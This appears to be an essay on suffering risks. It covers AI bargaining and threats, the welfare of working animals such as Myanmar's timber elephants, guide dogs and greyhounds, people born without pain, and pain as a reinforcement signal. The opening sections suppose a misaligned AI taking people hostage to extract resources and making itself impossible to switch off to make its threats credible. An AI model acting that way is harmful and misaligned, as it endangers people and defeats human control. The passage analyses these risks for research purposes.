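A keeper can also threaten one being to control another. If a misaligned AI held people whom a rival AI or government cared about, it could demand resources in return for not hurting them. It could be indifferent to their welfare itself, since they would be useful only because the rival cared about them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom suggested that an AI might create conscious simulations and threaten to mistreat them.

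The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the power to hurt is most useful when held in reserve. Carrying out a threat that has failed usually has some downside for the threatener and no direct benefit, so a rational agent might seem unlikely to follow through.

But a target that expects this will ignore the threat, so the threatener has a reason to commit in advance to carrying it out. An AI might do so by changing its own goals or building a system that it can't switch off. The target also has a reason to commit to never giving in, so that nobody gains from threatening it. If each commits before learning what the other has done, the threatener hurts the hostages even though both sides would have preferred a deal.

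Suppose the threatener gains 10 if the target gives in, and pays 2 to carry out the threat if it refuses. If the chance of refusal is q, making the threat is worthwhile when

10(1 − q) > 2q

or when q is below about 83%. With a refusal rate of 80%, the threatener still gains 0.4 on average, although it carries out four threats in five. If hurting the hostages cost 40 instead of 2, it would make the threat only if q were below 20%. Cheap ways of hurting people therefore make threats more common and can also make a larger share of them end in harm.

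DiGiovanni argues that the known causes of war between rational human leaders would also apply to highly capable AIs. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main causes. Each side has private information about its own strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, and neither can be sure the other will keep a bargain. AIs might also disagree about what is fair. If two AIs must divide 100 units and each always rejects less than 60, no division satisfies both. Developers who train their systems separately might create such a mismatch without noticing.

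AIs might be better than people at avoiding these conflicts. If they could inspect each other's programs, each could commit to cooperating only with a program that would cooperate in return. They might also prove facts about themselves that a human leader could only assert. DiGiovanni points out that a threatening AI would have an incentive to avoid a conflict that left every party worse off. These methods require the AIs to trust that the program they inspect is the one that will act, and an AI that gains from secrecy may refuse inspection.

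Another proposal is meant to make threats harmless rather than prevent them. Baumann suggested in 2018 that an AI could adopt a surrogate goal, something otherwise unimportant that it learns to care about as much as it cares about protecting people. For example, it might want to prevent anyone from making a metal sphere of one exact size. A rival could then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to torture people, and would make only a sphere if negotiations failed.

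A surrogate goal works only if the rival believes it is real and expects threats against the sphere to work at least as well as threats against people. But if the sphere is much easier to threaten, the AI may face more threats than before and lose more resources. The AI must also respond to threats against the sphere exactly as it would have to threats against people, or the rival will go back to threatening people. Surrogate goals don't protect against an agent that enjoys cruelty, because that agent wants the suffering itself.

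Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalized the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). When two parties delegate a negotiation to agents, they can sometimes change the agents' instructions so that every likely outcome is at least as good for both as before, without agreeing on who should win. With a surrogate goal, the threatener can get the same concessions as before, and the people it would have hurt are safer.

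### Frequency, intensity and scale

By-product suffering is probably more common than suffering from coercion, because it needs only a keeper that ignores pain and a method that happens to cause it. Coercion also requires that the victim, or someone who cares about the victim, can understand the threat and change what they do. Many uses of living beings don't meet this condition. For example, a farmer can't threaten a hen into laying more eggs. DiGiovanni argues that most possible goals are indifferent to suffering, so any given agent is unlikely to create it deliberately. Coercion is an exception, because hurting people can help an indifferent agent achieve a goal that has nothing to do with pain.

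By DiGiovanni's figures, people killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion by 2020. Most of those animals' suffering was a by-product of raising them cheaply. Forced labour has affected far fewer beings, though it often lasted a lifetime and involved both by-product suffering and pain inflicted for control.

Suffering used for coercion can be more intense than suffering that is a by-product. The severity of by-product suffering depends on which method uses the fewest resources, and the keeper gains nothing by making it worse. But a threatener looks for whatever its target fears most, and the worst available pain may take no more effort to inflict than a milder one. Not every coercer goes that far. A virtual fence needs only a shock that most cattle would rather avoid, and a slaveholder who cripples a worker loses her labour. Someone who holds a worker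 only briefly loses less by injuring him, and Fenoaltea notes that a convict was lucky to survive his term as a galley oarsman. A hostage who does no work has even less protection, since the threatener only has to keep him alive and able to suffer.

Scale is harder to compare. By-product suffering grows with production, so an agent that wants more output may use more beings. An agent making threats needs only enough victims to persuade its target, but a powerful target might give in only to an enormous threat. Baumann leaves open how likely and how severe the different types of s-risk are, because the future distribution of suffering is uncertain.

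Coercion could account for most of the expected suffering even if it is much rarer than by-product suffering. Suppose by-product suffering occurs in 10 of 100 possible futures and coercive suffering in one, with equally many victims in each. Coercion then contributes more if the suffering it causes is over ten times as intense. If threats alone control nine-tenths of the coerced victims, so that only a tenth are hurt, the suffering of that tenth has to be over a hundred times as intense.

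## Working elephants, guide dogs and what made their lives better

Some animals work hard for people and still seem to live well. Elephants that haul logs in Myanmar spend their nights loose in the forest, and a guide dog usually sleeps in its user's home. These animals are the best evidence against the competition premise, that a keeper must give up yield, money or space to give a useful being a good life. If good treatment improves this kind of work enough to make up for what the keeper gives up, even an indifferent keeper would provide it. But their keepers are rarely indifferent, so it is hard to tell how much of the good treatment comes from the animals' usefulness.

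### The working life of a timber elephant

Myanmar has about 5,000 captive elephants, more than any other country. The state-owned Myanma Timber Enterprise (MTE) owns over half of them and uses them to drag logs through forests where the monsoon turns the soil to deep mud.

Lahdenperä, Mar and colleagues (2018), in *Differences in age-specific mortality between wild-caught and captive-born Asian elephants*, describe the government's rules for this work. In 2010, elephants aged 17 to 55 worked three to five days a week, usually five or six hours a day, and could extract at most 400 tons of timber a year. Females rest from the middle of pregnancy until the calf's first birthday, then do light work while they nurse it. All elephants retire at 55. Officials record each elephant's health, calves and death in a logbook. Crawley, Lahdenperä and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating changes within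 the handling system of the largest semi-captive population*, add that the elephants rest through the hot season, from March to May, and that a veterinarian examines each one at least once a month. Every elephant has its own handler, called a mahout.

After work the mahouts release the elephants into the forest, with hobbles on their legs to keep them from wandering too far. There the elephants find their own food, mix with wild elephants and mate without supervision. An adult eats about 180 kg a day, according to Gulf News' *Unemployed, the elephants grow restless, and heavier*, so letting it forage saves the MTE a great deal of money. The cheapest way to house a timber elephant is therefore in a forest with other elephants, whereas the cheapest housing for a laboratory mouse is a bare cage.

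### Survival in camps, zoos and the wild

*Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* (Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues, *Science*, 2008) compared 786 female elephants in European zoos with 2,905 MTE elephants and 1,089 wild African elephants in Amboseli National Park, Kenya. The table gives median lifespans for females, excluding premature births and stillbirths.

| Group | Median lifespan (years) |
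|---|---|
| Asian, born in zoos | 18.9 |
| Asian, born in captivity and owned by the MTE | 41.7 |
| African, born in zoos | 16.9 |
| African, wild, all deaths | 35.9 |
| African, wild, without deaths that people caused | 56.0 |

Asian elephants in timber camps lived more than twice as long as those in zoos. In the camps, a female's first pregnancy had an 83% chance of producing a calf that lived to age one, compared with 42% in zoos. Clubb and colleagues had no data on wild Asian elephants, so they couldn't tell whether logging shortens life compared with living in the wild. By 2005, when the zoo data end, survival in zoos had begun to improve for adult African elephants but not for adult Asian elephants.

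Clubb and colleagues suggest that stress, obesity or both probably caused the early deaths in zoos. Stress, at least, is bad for welfare, so the early deaths are some evidence of poor welfare, even though a long life can still be a bad one. The comparison also shows that affection isn't enough. Zoo elephants have attentive keepers, regular meals and veterinary care, yet they died much younger than elephants that drag logs for a state company. The timber elephants had exercise, natural food and the company of relatives, all of which the MTE could provide at almost no cost.

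### Taming and capture

The calves of working elephants live with their mothers, almost untouched by people, until they are four or five. Then mahouts lead the mother away and restrain the calf with ropes and a band around its chest. Several times a day, a group of men surround the calf, rub it all over and sing to it to get it used to their hands and voices. They reward obedience and punish aggression. They loosen the ropes over the first week or so, and after about a month the calf forages freely again, though its training continues for years.

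Taming begins at the most dangerous time of a calf's life after infancy. Crawley, Lahdenperä and colleagues (2020), in *Taming age mortality in semi-captive Asian elephants*, found that the yearly risk of death rose by 55% in males and 66% in females between the ages of three and four. Of 1,947 calves that reached the age of four, 171 died within the next year and a half. Wild African elephants show no such rise. Calves lose their mother's milk and company just as taming begins, so these figures don't show how much of the rise is due to the ropes and punishment and how much to the separation.

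Crawley, Nandar and colleagues (2024) later measured the stress of taming directly in *Asian elephant calf physiology and mahout perspectives during taming in Myanmar*, using blood and dung samples from 41 calves. By the third day, stress hormones in the dung had risen by a median of 51%, compared with 17% in trained adults at the same camps. An enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle rose almost sevenfold by the ninth day, probably because the calves fought the ropes. Most measures settled within seven to ten days, but one sign of longer-lasting stress took up to two months. Taming therefore seems to cause severe distress for a small part of the life of an elephant, which may live another forty years.

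When Crawley and colleagues asked 163 mahouts how they felt while a calf was tied up, 63% said they felt pity but thought it necessary, and another 21% said they felt sad. Most doubted that anyone could tame an elephant with rewards alone, mainly because they feared for their lives. In the past, MTE elephants killed 10 to 20 mahouts a year. The punishment is coercive suffering, and mahouts use it because the strength they need from an elephant also makes the animal dangerous.

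Capturing wild elephants does more lasting harm. Lahdenperä and colleagues compared 2,072 elephants that people had caught between 1951 and 2000 with 3,078 born in captivity. All of them did the same work under the same rules. The extra yearly risk of death t years after capture was roughly

x(t) = x₀ × 2^(−t/1.92)

where x₀ is the extra risk at the start. For an elephant caught at five, x₀ was 2.7 percentage points, and for one caught at 40 it was 6.0. The extra risk halved about every two years and took about a decade to fall below 0.1 points. Even in the best conditions, capture shortened median lifespan by about three years, and in worse conditions by more than seven. These figures leave out elephants that died during the capture itself, which other researchers put at between 5% and 30%.

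Myanmar banned the routine capture of wild elephants in the 1990s. Calves born after 2000 were less than a third as likely to die at taming age as those born in the 1970s. The ban may be part of the reason, since Myanma Timber Enterprise could no longer replace a dead calf with a wild elephant and so had more reason to keep calves alive. But veterinary care and taming methods changed in the same period, and nobody has worked out how much each change contributed.

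### Guide dogs and other assistance dogs

A guide dog has to watch for kerbs, cars and low branches, and to disobey a command that would lead its user into danger. Fear is a poor way to get such careful work, as Fenoaltea argued about slaves who pruned vines. Harsh training can also harm dogs. *Testing the Level of Cortisol in Dogs*, a review, reports that dogs had more of this stress hormone in their saliva after training with unpleasant methods. Other research that Crawley and colleagues cite found that such dogs were more pessimistic up to a month later. In another study, though, shock collars that skilled trainers had used predictably had no detectable effect on behaviour after a year.

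Studies of dogs at work are mostly reassuring but limited. In Austria, an independent authority must certify every guide dog. In the test, the dog guides its trainer and then a blind tester it doesn't know. *Balancing Objectivity and Welfare*, a recent study of these tests, found no significant difference in the dogs' cortisol between the two phases. The dogs turned around more often with the tester, perhaps for reassurance, but tended to show fewer signs of stress, and the tester praised them more. Evidently a guide dog doesn't need a familiar trainer to stay calm on a short walk. The comparison doesn't show how stressful guiding is, because the dogs were guiding in both phases. Research on therapy dogs, which visit patients, has given mixed results. *Preparing Therapy Dogs for Animal-Assisted Services*, a recent review, attributes this to small samples and inconsistent methods, and concludes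 that these dogs' welfare varies greatly with the setting.

According to *Decoding the path to success*, between 30% and 70% of the dogs that organizations train for assistance work fail because of their behaviour or health. The dogs that researchers later study on the job are therefore unusually calm and healthy, and their low stress is partly a result of this selection, not just of good treatment. The organizations also place dogs where they are needed, not where each dog would do best, and a poor match may stress a dog for years. For example, a dog that dislikes touch on its body could work well as an alert dog for a deaf person, wearing only a small vest on its collar, but a guide dog has to wear a harness.

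The calm temperament that trainers look for can leave a dog unprotected. The recent paper *PTSD assistance dogs* notes that people expect a dog helping someone with post-traumatic stress disorder to stay calm and never retaliate, even under severe stress. Some handlers are prone to anger, and their dogs may have no way to leave. A handler can mistreat a well-chosen assistance dog with very little risk to himself, unlike a mahout, who risks his life if he mistreats an elephant.

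### Racing greyhounds

Racing greyhounds have often fared badly, even though the work suits their love of chasing and their owners can make money by keeping them fit enough to win.

*Risk-Factors for Soft-Tissue Injuries, Lacerations and Fractures During Racing in Greyhounds* covers 4,914 dogs that raced in New Zealand between September 2014 and July 2020. They made 218,700 starts, about 45 each, and 53% of them were injured at least once. There were 235 catastrophic injuries, which is only about one for every 930 starts but about one for every 21 dogs. About half of the fractures ended in death. In December 2024 New Zealand's government announced that it would end greyhound racing.

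The industry's income helps to explain these injuries. *Patterns of Racing and Career Duration of Racing Greyhounds in New Zealand* notes that most of the money comes from betting and that the amount people bet depends on the number of races. The industry can therefore keep earning without any particular dog having a long career, as long as there are enough dogs for the next race. In Australia, owners may feel pressure to race their dogs as often as physically possible, according to *A Pilot Study of Methods for Evaluating the Effects of Arousal*.

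The same paper describes "wastage", the industry's term for greyhounds never starting to race or leaving racing because they are lame or won't chase. Some go to new homes, some stay with their owners and some are euthanised, but at the time nobody in the industry tracked how many. Chang, Descovich and colleagues (2022) reviewed official records from three states for *Greyhound morbidity and mortality in Australia* and still found little tracking of dogs throughout their lives. An Irish television documentary put the number of greyhounds killed for poor performance at 6,000 a year, according to *The Political Salience of Animal Protection in the Republic of Ireland (2011–2020)*. That figure comes from journalists and may not be exact, but the industry can't easily provide a better one without tracking its dogs.

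### What the well-treated animals have in common

The three cases make it possible to test several explanations of why useful animals sometimes live well.

| Possible explanation | MTE elephants | Guide dogs | Racing greyhounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work needs health and cooperation | Yes, for decades | Yes, for years | Yes, for a short career |
| Costly to replace | Yes, more so since the capture ban | Yes | Usually not |
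| One keeper each | Yes, but he often changes | Yes | A trainer usually has many dogs |
| Work resembles natural behaviour | Only in part | Only in part | Yes |
| Cheapest keeping suits the animal | Yes | Partly | No |
| Fondness or legal protection | Both | Both | Some of each |

The weakest explanation is that animals do well when their work resembles natural behaviour. Chasing a lure is much closer to what a greyhound would do by itself than hauling teak is to an elephant's normal life, but a dog that enjoys running may go on racing until it breaks a leg. Some trainers have used live animals as bait to make dogs keener to chase. A television programme exposed this in Australia in 2015, and two jurisdictions there banned greyhound racing, though one reversed its ban, according to *Social License and Animal Welfare*.

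Having one keeper matters less than it might seem. Mahouts in Myanmar no longer typically spend decades with one elephant. In interviews between 2016 and 2018, the typical mahout was 22, had three years' experience and had been with his current elephant for 12 months. Most of the experienced staff Crawley and colleagues questioned agreed that mahouts used to be older and more experienced, but most also thought elephants used to be treated worse. A stable partnership still has some value to an owner. *Handler familiarity helps to improve working performance during novel situations* (Liehrmann, Crawley and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of 52 timber elephants, which worked better in unfamiliar situations with a handler they knew.

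The cost of replacing an animal explains more. Suppose that harder work earns an extra g a year but raises the animal's yearly chance of death or crippling injury by d. If a replacement costs K, an indifferent keeper works the animal harder whenever

g > dK

If overworking an animal earns the keeper an extra $500 a year but adds a 5% risk of having to replace it, he breaks even when a replacement costs $10,000. He would overwork an animal that costs $2,000 to replace, because he expects to lose only $100 a year, and would spare one that costs $50,000. This reasoning protects a guide dog well, since it takes about two years to raise and train, but gives a slow greyhound almost no protection.

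High value protects an animal only against harm that ends or reduces its work. Pain that doesn't affect the work is not part of d. The protection also weakens as the animal ages, since the keeper would soon have to replace it anyway, and fails if he doesn't expect to keep it for long. Thailand's logging elephants belonged to the same species as Myanmar's and did similar work. But in a book for FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, Richard Lair described Thai loggers who gave elephants amphetamines to make them work harder. Smithsonian Magazine's *Big Trouble* reports that illegal loggers worked elephants to death. Loggers who might soon lose their timber or be jailed had little reason to protect an elephant's long-term health.

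The danger elephants pose to their keepers can improve their treatment or worsen it. Myanmar's military governments gave people few social protections but largely respected a labour code for elephants that dates from British colonial times. Handlers interviewed for a story carried by Gulf News said this was partly because an overworked elephant is very dangerous. But danger is also the mahouts' main reason for taming calves by force.

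Useful animals therefore seem to fare best when their work depends on lasting health and willing effort, when losing one is expensive, when their keepers expect to need them for years, and when a cheap way of keeping them also happens to give them what they want. These conditions protect animals only while they are useful.

### When the work ends

Myanmar's logging declined because the country was running out of forest. A log ban took effect on 1 April 2014, and Campbell (2014) warned in *Burma* that thousands of working elephants faced a dire future. In 2016 the government halted logging across the country for a year, and for ten years in one central region. The elephant expert Khyne U Mar estimated that about 2,500 elephants had no work, according to Gulf News. Owners said idle elephants got fat and lost their tempers more easily.

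The effect of the one-year ban depended on who owned the elephant. The state's elephants were unaffected, according to The Nature Conservancy's *Saving Myanmar's Timber Elephants* (2018). Mongabay's *Myanmar ponders what to do with its out of work elephants* (2020) reports that the MTE kept paying their mahouts, at a cost of about $6.6 million a year. The MTE opened 22 camps to tourists, but these employed only about 250 of its more than 2,900 elephants, and it began preparing 12 others for release. Freedom has risks too, including poachers, who killed seven of 19 wild elephants that researchers were tracking between 2015 and 2017.

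After the MTE stopped hiring privately owned elephants, many owners could no longer pay for their upkeep. Some sold elephants to Thailand for tourist shows and treks, and Mongabay lists killing the animal and selling its parts as another option. One owner of six idle elephants insisted he would never sell them because he loved them too much.

Myanmar's timber trade has continued since the army seized power in 2021. Forest Trends' *An Update on the Impact of International Sanctions on Myanmar’s Forest Sector* (2026) finds that importing countries reported buying $1.45 billion of forest products, much more than Myanmar reported selling to them, so some elephants probably still have logging work. But several governments have sanctioned the MTE, which may leave it less money for elephants without work.

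Lair, writing for FAO, saw the same thing across the fastest-developing Asian countries, where elephants that were no longer useful declined in number and lived in much worse conditions. Tourism has since given many Thai elephants a new use, but *Changing trends in elephant camp management in northern Thailand* found that camps had no enforced standards and some did not meet the animals' needs. That use can also disappear suddenly. When Thailand banned international travel in April 2020, camps in one province went from about 100 visitors a day to fewer than two, according to *Effect of the COVID-19 pandemic and international travel ban*.

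An animal that has stopped being useful does well mainly if somebody wants it for its own sake. Dogs have an advantage over elephants here, because many people want one as a pet. Families commonly adopt guide dogs that fail their training or retire. Greyhounds that find homes can do well too. *Greyhounds under general veterinary care in the UK during 2016* reports that the greyhounds British vets treated that year lived to 11.4 years on average, though this leaves out dogs that died before they could become pets.

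### Separating usefulness from affection

Nearly every well-treated working animal is useful and also has someone who cares about it or a law that protects it. One way to separate these influences is to ask which parts of its treatment a keeper who wanted only the work would still provide.

A timber company with no concern for its elephants would still let them forage at night to save on food. It would treat a sick elephant that had years of work left, and if it couldn't capture new elephants, it would rest pregnant females to get healthy calves. Limits on working hours protect elephants from exhaustion and mahouts from angry elephants, but nobody has shown that the current limits would yield the most timber. It is much harder to explain by usefulness why elephants are retired at 55, or why men are paid to look after thousands of idle ones. Law, affection or national pride must account for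 most of that.

With guide dogs, it is even harder to separate concern for the animal from interest in its work. Charities usually train the dogs, volunteers often raise them, and users live with them for years. But a trainer indifferent to the dogs would probably also avoid harsh methods, feed them properly and reject nervous ones. That trainer would have no reason to let a dog play once play no longer improved its work, or to find it a home when it stopped working.

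Comparing Myanmar's state and private elephants gives a rough test of how much rules improve their care. Both groups haul logs, but the state-run MTE has about 50 vets of its own, while private owners often don't want to call one. The MTE gives calves a constant supply of food during taming, whereas Crawley and colleagues note that fasting is routine for private calves. Private owners often inherit their elephants and may be very fond of them, so affection and usefulness together don't guarantee the care that state elephants get. But private owners also have less money, which may explain part of the difference.

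## People born unable to feel pain

Pain makes an elephant with an injured foot put less weight on it, which gives the foot time to heal. If a body needs pain to stay in working order, even a very capable optimizer might leave it in place, because it would lose something by removing it. If not, the optimizer could remove pain at no loss, though it would still need a reason to. A few people have never felt pain, and their injuries are some of the best evidence on how much a body needs it.

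### How one faulty channel abolishes pain

Doctors call the condition congenital insensitivity to pain. Researchers discovered its best understood form through a ten-year-old boy who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals in street performances. He died before his fourteenth birthday, after jumping off the roof of a house. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) describes him and six other children, aged 4 to 14, from three families with roots in northern Pakistan. None of the six had ever felt pain.

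The researchers squeezed the children's Achilles tendons, pressed a thumbnail into their fingertips and drew blood. The children felt all of this but found none of it painful or unpleasant. They could also feel touch, warmth, cold and tickling, and their parents, teachers and doctors considered their intelligence normal.

Their insensitivity probably begins in the nerve cells that respond to damage. Normally, heat or pressure lets a little electric charge into the cell's ending. If the voltage rises far enough, channels in the cell's membrane open and let in charged sodium, which raises the voltage further and opens more channels. An electrical pulse then travels along the nerve to the spinal cord. According to *Novel Mutations Mapping to the Fourth Sodium Channel Domain of Nav1.7*, researchers think that one of these channels, Nav1.7, triggers a pulse in response to a weak disturbance.

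All six children had inherited two faulty copies of SCN9A, the gene for the Nav1.7 channel. When Cox and colleagues put the normal gene into cultured kidney cells, the channels carried a current more than a hundred times the background level. With any of the three mutations they found in the families, the current was no greater than background. Other SCN9A mutations make the channel open too easily, and people who carry them get attacks of burning pain from mild warmth or exercise.

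### Burns, fractures and worn joints

All six children had badly bitten their lips or tongue before they were four, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had suffered broken bones or bone infections, which were discovered only because the child limped or stopped using an arm. Two had been scalded without feeling pain.

The damage builds up with age. *Mutant SCN9A Susceptible to Charcot Neuroarthropathy* describes a man who bit his fingers as a baby, repeatedly broke bones from the age of ten and later burned his fingers on cigarettes. By his thirties, several of his joints were swollen, unstable and deformed. People normally shift their weight when a joint aches, but he had kept putting weight on joints that were already damaged.

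Some patients also take risks that pain would discourage. *Charcot spinal arthropathy* describes a man who often jumped from great heights. He lost a leg below the knee, had serious spinal injuries by 42 and developed an abscess in his spine at 59. He reportedly suffered "immense pain" during one hospital stay, so he may not have been completely insensitive to pain.

In another form of the condition, people can't sweat either. Rahalkar, Rahalkar and Joshi (2008), in *Congenital insensitivity to pain and anhidrosis*, describe a five-year-old boy with an infected bone in his foot who was gradually losing the tips of his fingers and toes. According to another report with the same title, many patients injure themselves out of curiosity. Fractures can also heal badly because nobody takes them seriously. *From the Destruction of Two Lumbar Segments to Thoracic‐Lumbar‐Pelvic Fusion* describes a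 girl of about three who broke several bones but felt no pain and could say little about what was wrong. Her family did not keep the limb strictly still, so it healed slowly and she began to limp.

These reports cover very few people. Rahalkar and colleagues' case series has only two patients, and doctors have reported only a few hundred cases of the form without sweating worldwide. The report on curious patients gives a much higher figure of one person in 25,000, but that would mean more than 300,000 people alive today, which is hard to believe even if doctors miss most cases.

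The reported patients may also be unrepresentative. Many of the reports come from surgeons, who see people after something has gone badly wrong. For example, *Total hip arthroplasty in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain* (Erdil, Bilsel and colleagues, 2012) describes a 37-year-old woman who needed a new hip after a series of fractures. A careful person who feels no pain may never see a specialist, but some people with the condition probably die young, before anyone diagnoses them.

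It is therefore hard to say how much the condition shortens life. The street performer died in an accident, and so did the Chinese man's older brother, who had similar symptoms. Cox and colleagues knew of no increase in early deaths in the three families, but the oldest child they examined was 14. People who can't sweat may also die of overheating, so their early deaths are not good evidence that the lack of pain shortens life.

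### A Scottish woman with little pain or fear

No one investigated why Jo Cameron felt so little pain until she was 66. She had a thumb operation at a hospital in Inverness that is normally very painful to recover from, and the only painkiller she took afterwards was paracetamol. A year earlier, surgeons had replaced her hip, which was severely worn but had never hurt. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019) report in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* that she often noticed burns only when she smelled her flesh burning, and that eating Scotch bonnet chillies gave her a "pleasant glow".

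Cameron also seems to feel very little fear or sadness. She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent car accident. Her main complaint was a poor memory. She often forgot words mid-sentence and mislaid her keys.

The probable cause is a lack of FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide. The body makes anandamide, which acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Cameron has a common variant that weakens the enzyme, and she is missing some DNA from a neighbouring gene called FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained 70% more anandamide than the blood of four other people. Her son, who has the missing stretch but not the common variant, is partly insensitive to pain.

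Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, deleted the same stretch of DNA from cultured cells, which reduced the activity of the FAAH gene by about half. In Cameron's own skin cells, a gene linked to mood (BDNF) was more active than usual. Another gene (ACKR3), whose protein normally removes some of the body's natural opioids, was less active. These changes could help explain why she is cheerful and feels little pain. But the researchers compared one patient with only four other people and found large differences in more than a thousand genes, so nobody can be sure which ones matter.

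Her case is some evidence that a person can live into old age with very little pain, but she did come to harm. According to *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, she broke her arm as a child and got no treatment until the bone had begun to set at an odd angle. As an adult, she left her hip and hand untreated until it was almost too late. Her wounds also heal unusually fast, perhaps because of the same mutations, so she may recover from injuries that would disable others. She could also smell her burns, whereas people with SCN9A mutations often have no sense of smell, according to *Functional confirmation that the R1488\* variant in SCN9A results in complete loss-of-function*.

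A keeper could not count on making people cheerful by blocking FAAH. In *Functional Variation in the FAAH Gene Is Directly Associated with Subjective Well-Being*, a study of 2,822 people, those with the common variant that raises anandamide had slightly lower well-being, and the difference was in the same direction in data from 126,132 people in the UK Biobank. Drugs that block FAAH have also failed so far as painkillers in human trials. Cameron's temperament may depend on her rare combination of mutations, or she may have been cheerful anyway.

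The same essay describes the Marsili family, who feel pain only briefly. They break bones and get scars but avoid the worst injuries common among people who feel no pain. Brief pain may therefore provide much of the protection that longer pain does.

### Paul Brand's artificial warnings

Leprosy can destroy the nerves in a person's hands and feet. People long thought the disease also made fingers and toes rot away. The surgeon Paul Brand, who treated leprosy patients in India and later in Louisiana, argued that patients lost their fingers and toes through injury and infection because they no longer had pain to warn them. The International Leprosy Association credits him with showing that much of this damage was preventable.

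Brand's team tried to supply the missing warnings with gloves and socks containing sensors that measured pressure and heat (Brand and Yancey, 1993, *The gift nobody wants*). At first the sensors triggered a sound in a hearing aid, a hum when the pressure was safe and a loud buzz when it was dangerous. A patient who was turning a screwdriver too hard would hear the buzz and keep turning. Flashing lights worked no better than the sounds.

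The team then tried an electric shock to a part of the body that could still feel, such as the armpit. Patients could not easily ignore this, but they could switch it off. One patient disconnected the shock to wrench a stuck bolt loose, then reconnected it. The sensors were also expensive and broke easily, and Brand eventually abandoned the project.

His patients understood what the buzz meant, but it was too weak to keep them from doing what they wanted. A single hard turn of a screwdriver usually causes little visible harm, while stopping leaves the job unfinished. Someone who makes this choice many times a day can ruin a hand without ever making a decision that seems foolish. The shock was strong enough to stop patients, but they could remove it whenever it got in their way.

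This account comes from a memoir, not a controlled trial, and painless warnings might work better when they are easier to obey. For example, someone who had already lost a toe to an infected wound might well sit down for a moment when a buzzer signaled that she should take weight off her foot, since that is easier than giving up on a stuck bolt.

### Noticing pain without minding it

A pain system has to detect damage, force the person to attend to it, and teach her to avoid whatever caused it. These usually happen together, but in these cases some happen without the others.

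| Case | Detects damage | Forces attention | Teaches avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCN9A mutations | No | No | Only through other people |
| Brand's sounds and lights | Yes | Rarely | Little |
| Brand's electric shock | Yes | Until the patient disconnects it | Little |
| Pain asymbolia | Yes | Weakly | Poorly |
| The Marsili family | Yes | Briefly | In part |

The older children Cox and colleagues examined had learned from other people which events should hurt, and they acted as if in pain after football tackles. Knowing this gives some protection, but it didn't keep the street performer from jumping off a roof, which he must have known was dangerous.

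People with pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, recognize pain but are not distressed by it. They can point to the place where a pin pricks them and call the feeling painful, and some smile while doing so. Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six such patients in 1988. The patients seemed unable to learn to protect themselves from painful things, and some did not react normally to threats either.

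Drugs and surgery can have a similar effect. Gwern's essay quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote in 1978 that patients given morphine after a pain has begun often find the pain as intense as before but no longer mind it. People who had undergone a lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain, reported the same. The reverse happened to a German man after a stroke. He could not recognize heat or pain on part of his body, but when researchers applied enough heat to one spot on his arm, he became agitated and called the feeling clearly unpleasant. He could not describe it as burning or even as slight pain.

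These cases make it very likely that the brain uses partly separate processes to register that something is wrong and to make pain unpleasant. A mind can therefore know that its body is damaged without suffering. It is less certain whether that mind will then protect the body. A hospital patient on morphine is safe because nurses look after the wound, but a person with asymbolia who lives alone has to look after his own wounds.

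### Pain as a learning signal

In reinforcement learning, a computer program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Pain seems to work partly like a low reward. A child who touches a hot stove feels pain at once and learns not to touch it again.

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* uses this comparison to explain why pain is so hard to dismiss. People plan quickly and cleverly, but their plans can be wrong. Natural selection corrects bad plans reliably, but only by killing people or leaving them without children. The essay argues that pain corrects them earlier, and that because it hurts, people can't reason it away. If they could turn pain off whenever a plan seemed more important, they would often run on a broken leg.

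The psychologist Shimon Edelman and his colleagues have a related theory that pain is a penalty the animal actually suffers, which makes its choice between actions more reliable (summarized in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Is there an evolutionary advantage to feeling pain?*, 2021). Brand's patients found that warnings that don't hurt are easy to override.

Both theories explain why a body needs a signal that its owner can't ignore, but they don't show that the signal has to feel bad. Brand's shock was a punishment, and he never compared it with an equally strong loss of pleasure.

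### A mind that runs on degrees of pleasure

The philosopher David Pearce hopes that future minds will be guided by "gradients of well-being". They would always feel good, but less good when something was wrong, so a burn might reduce a feeling from wonderful to pleasant. If this works, even a being that has to look after itself doesn't need to suffer.

The mathematics of reinforcement learning seems to support him. Suppose a program acts for a fixed number of steps T and receives the reward r₁ at the first step, r₂ at the second, and so on. All of these rewards are negative. If the programmer adds the same large number c to each, every reward becomes positive, and the new total is

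(r₁ + c) + (r₂ + c) + … + (r_T + c) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) + cT

Whatever the program does, its total reward rises by cT, so the best course of action is unchanged, even though the program no longer receives negative rewards.

This depends on T being fixed. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each minute it spends in a burning building, and the run ends when it leaves. It leaves at once. If the programmer adds 3 to each reward, the robot earns 2 points a minute in the fire and nothing after leaving, so it stays. It would leave only if it could earn more than 2 points a minute outside. Similarly, a mind motivated by pleasure alone would move away from something damaging only if it expected more pleasure elsewhere.

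Brian Tomasik discusses a deeper objection in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014). If adding a constant to its rewards doesn't change how an injured robot behaves, the robot will still cry out and struggle to escape. The computer scientist Lenhart Schubert concluded that the robot would still be in pain. Tomasik agrees that it would be absurd for happiness to depend on a minus sign in a program. He suggests that a negative experience is one the agent tries to escape and to have less of in future.

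This objection shows that relabelling the numbers is not enough to abolish suffering, but Pearce's minds may still be possible, because two minds might behave alike and feel different things. People often leave a pleasant conversation for a better one without suffering in the first, and Tomasik admits that the line between seeking and avoiding is blurred. But nobody knows whether a mind could flee a fire as fast as a human does while feeling good throughout.

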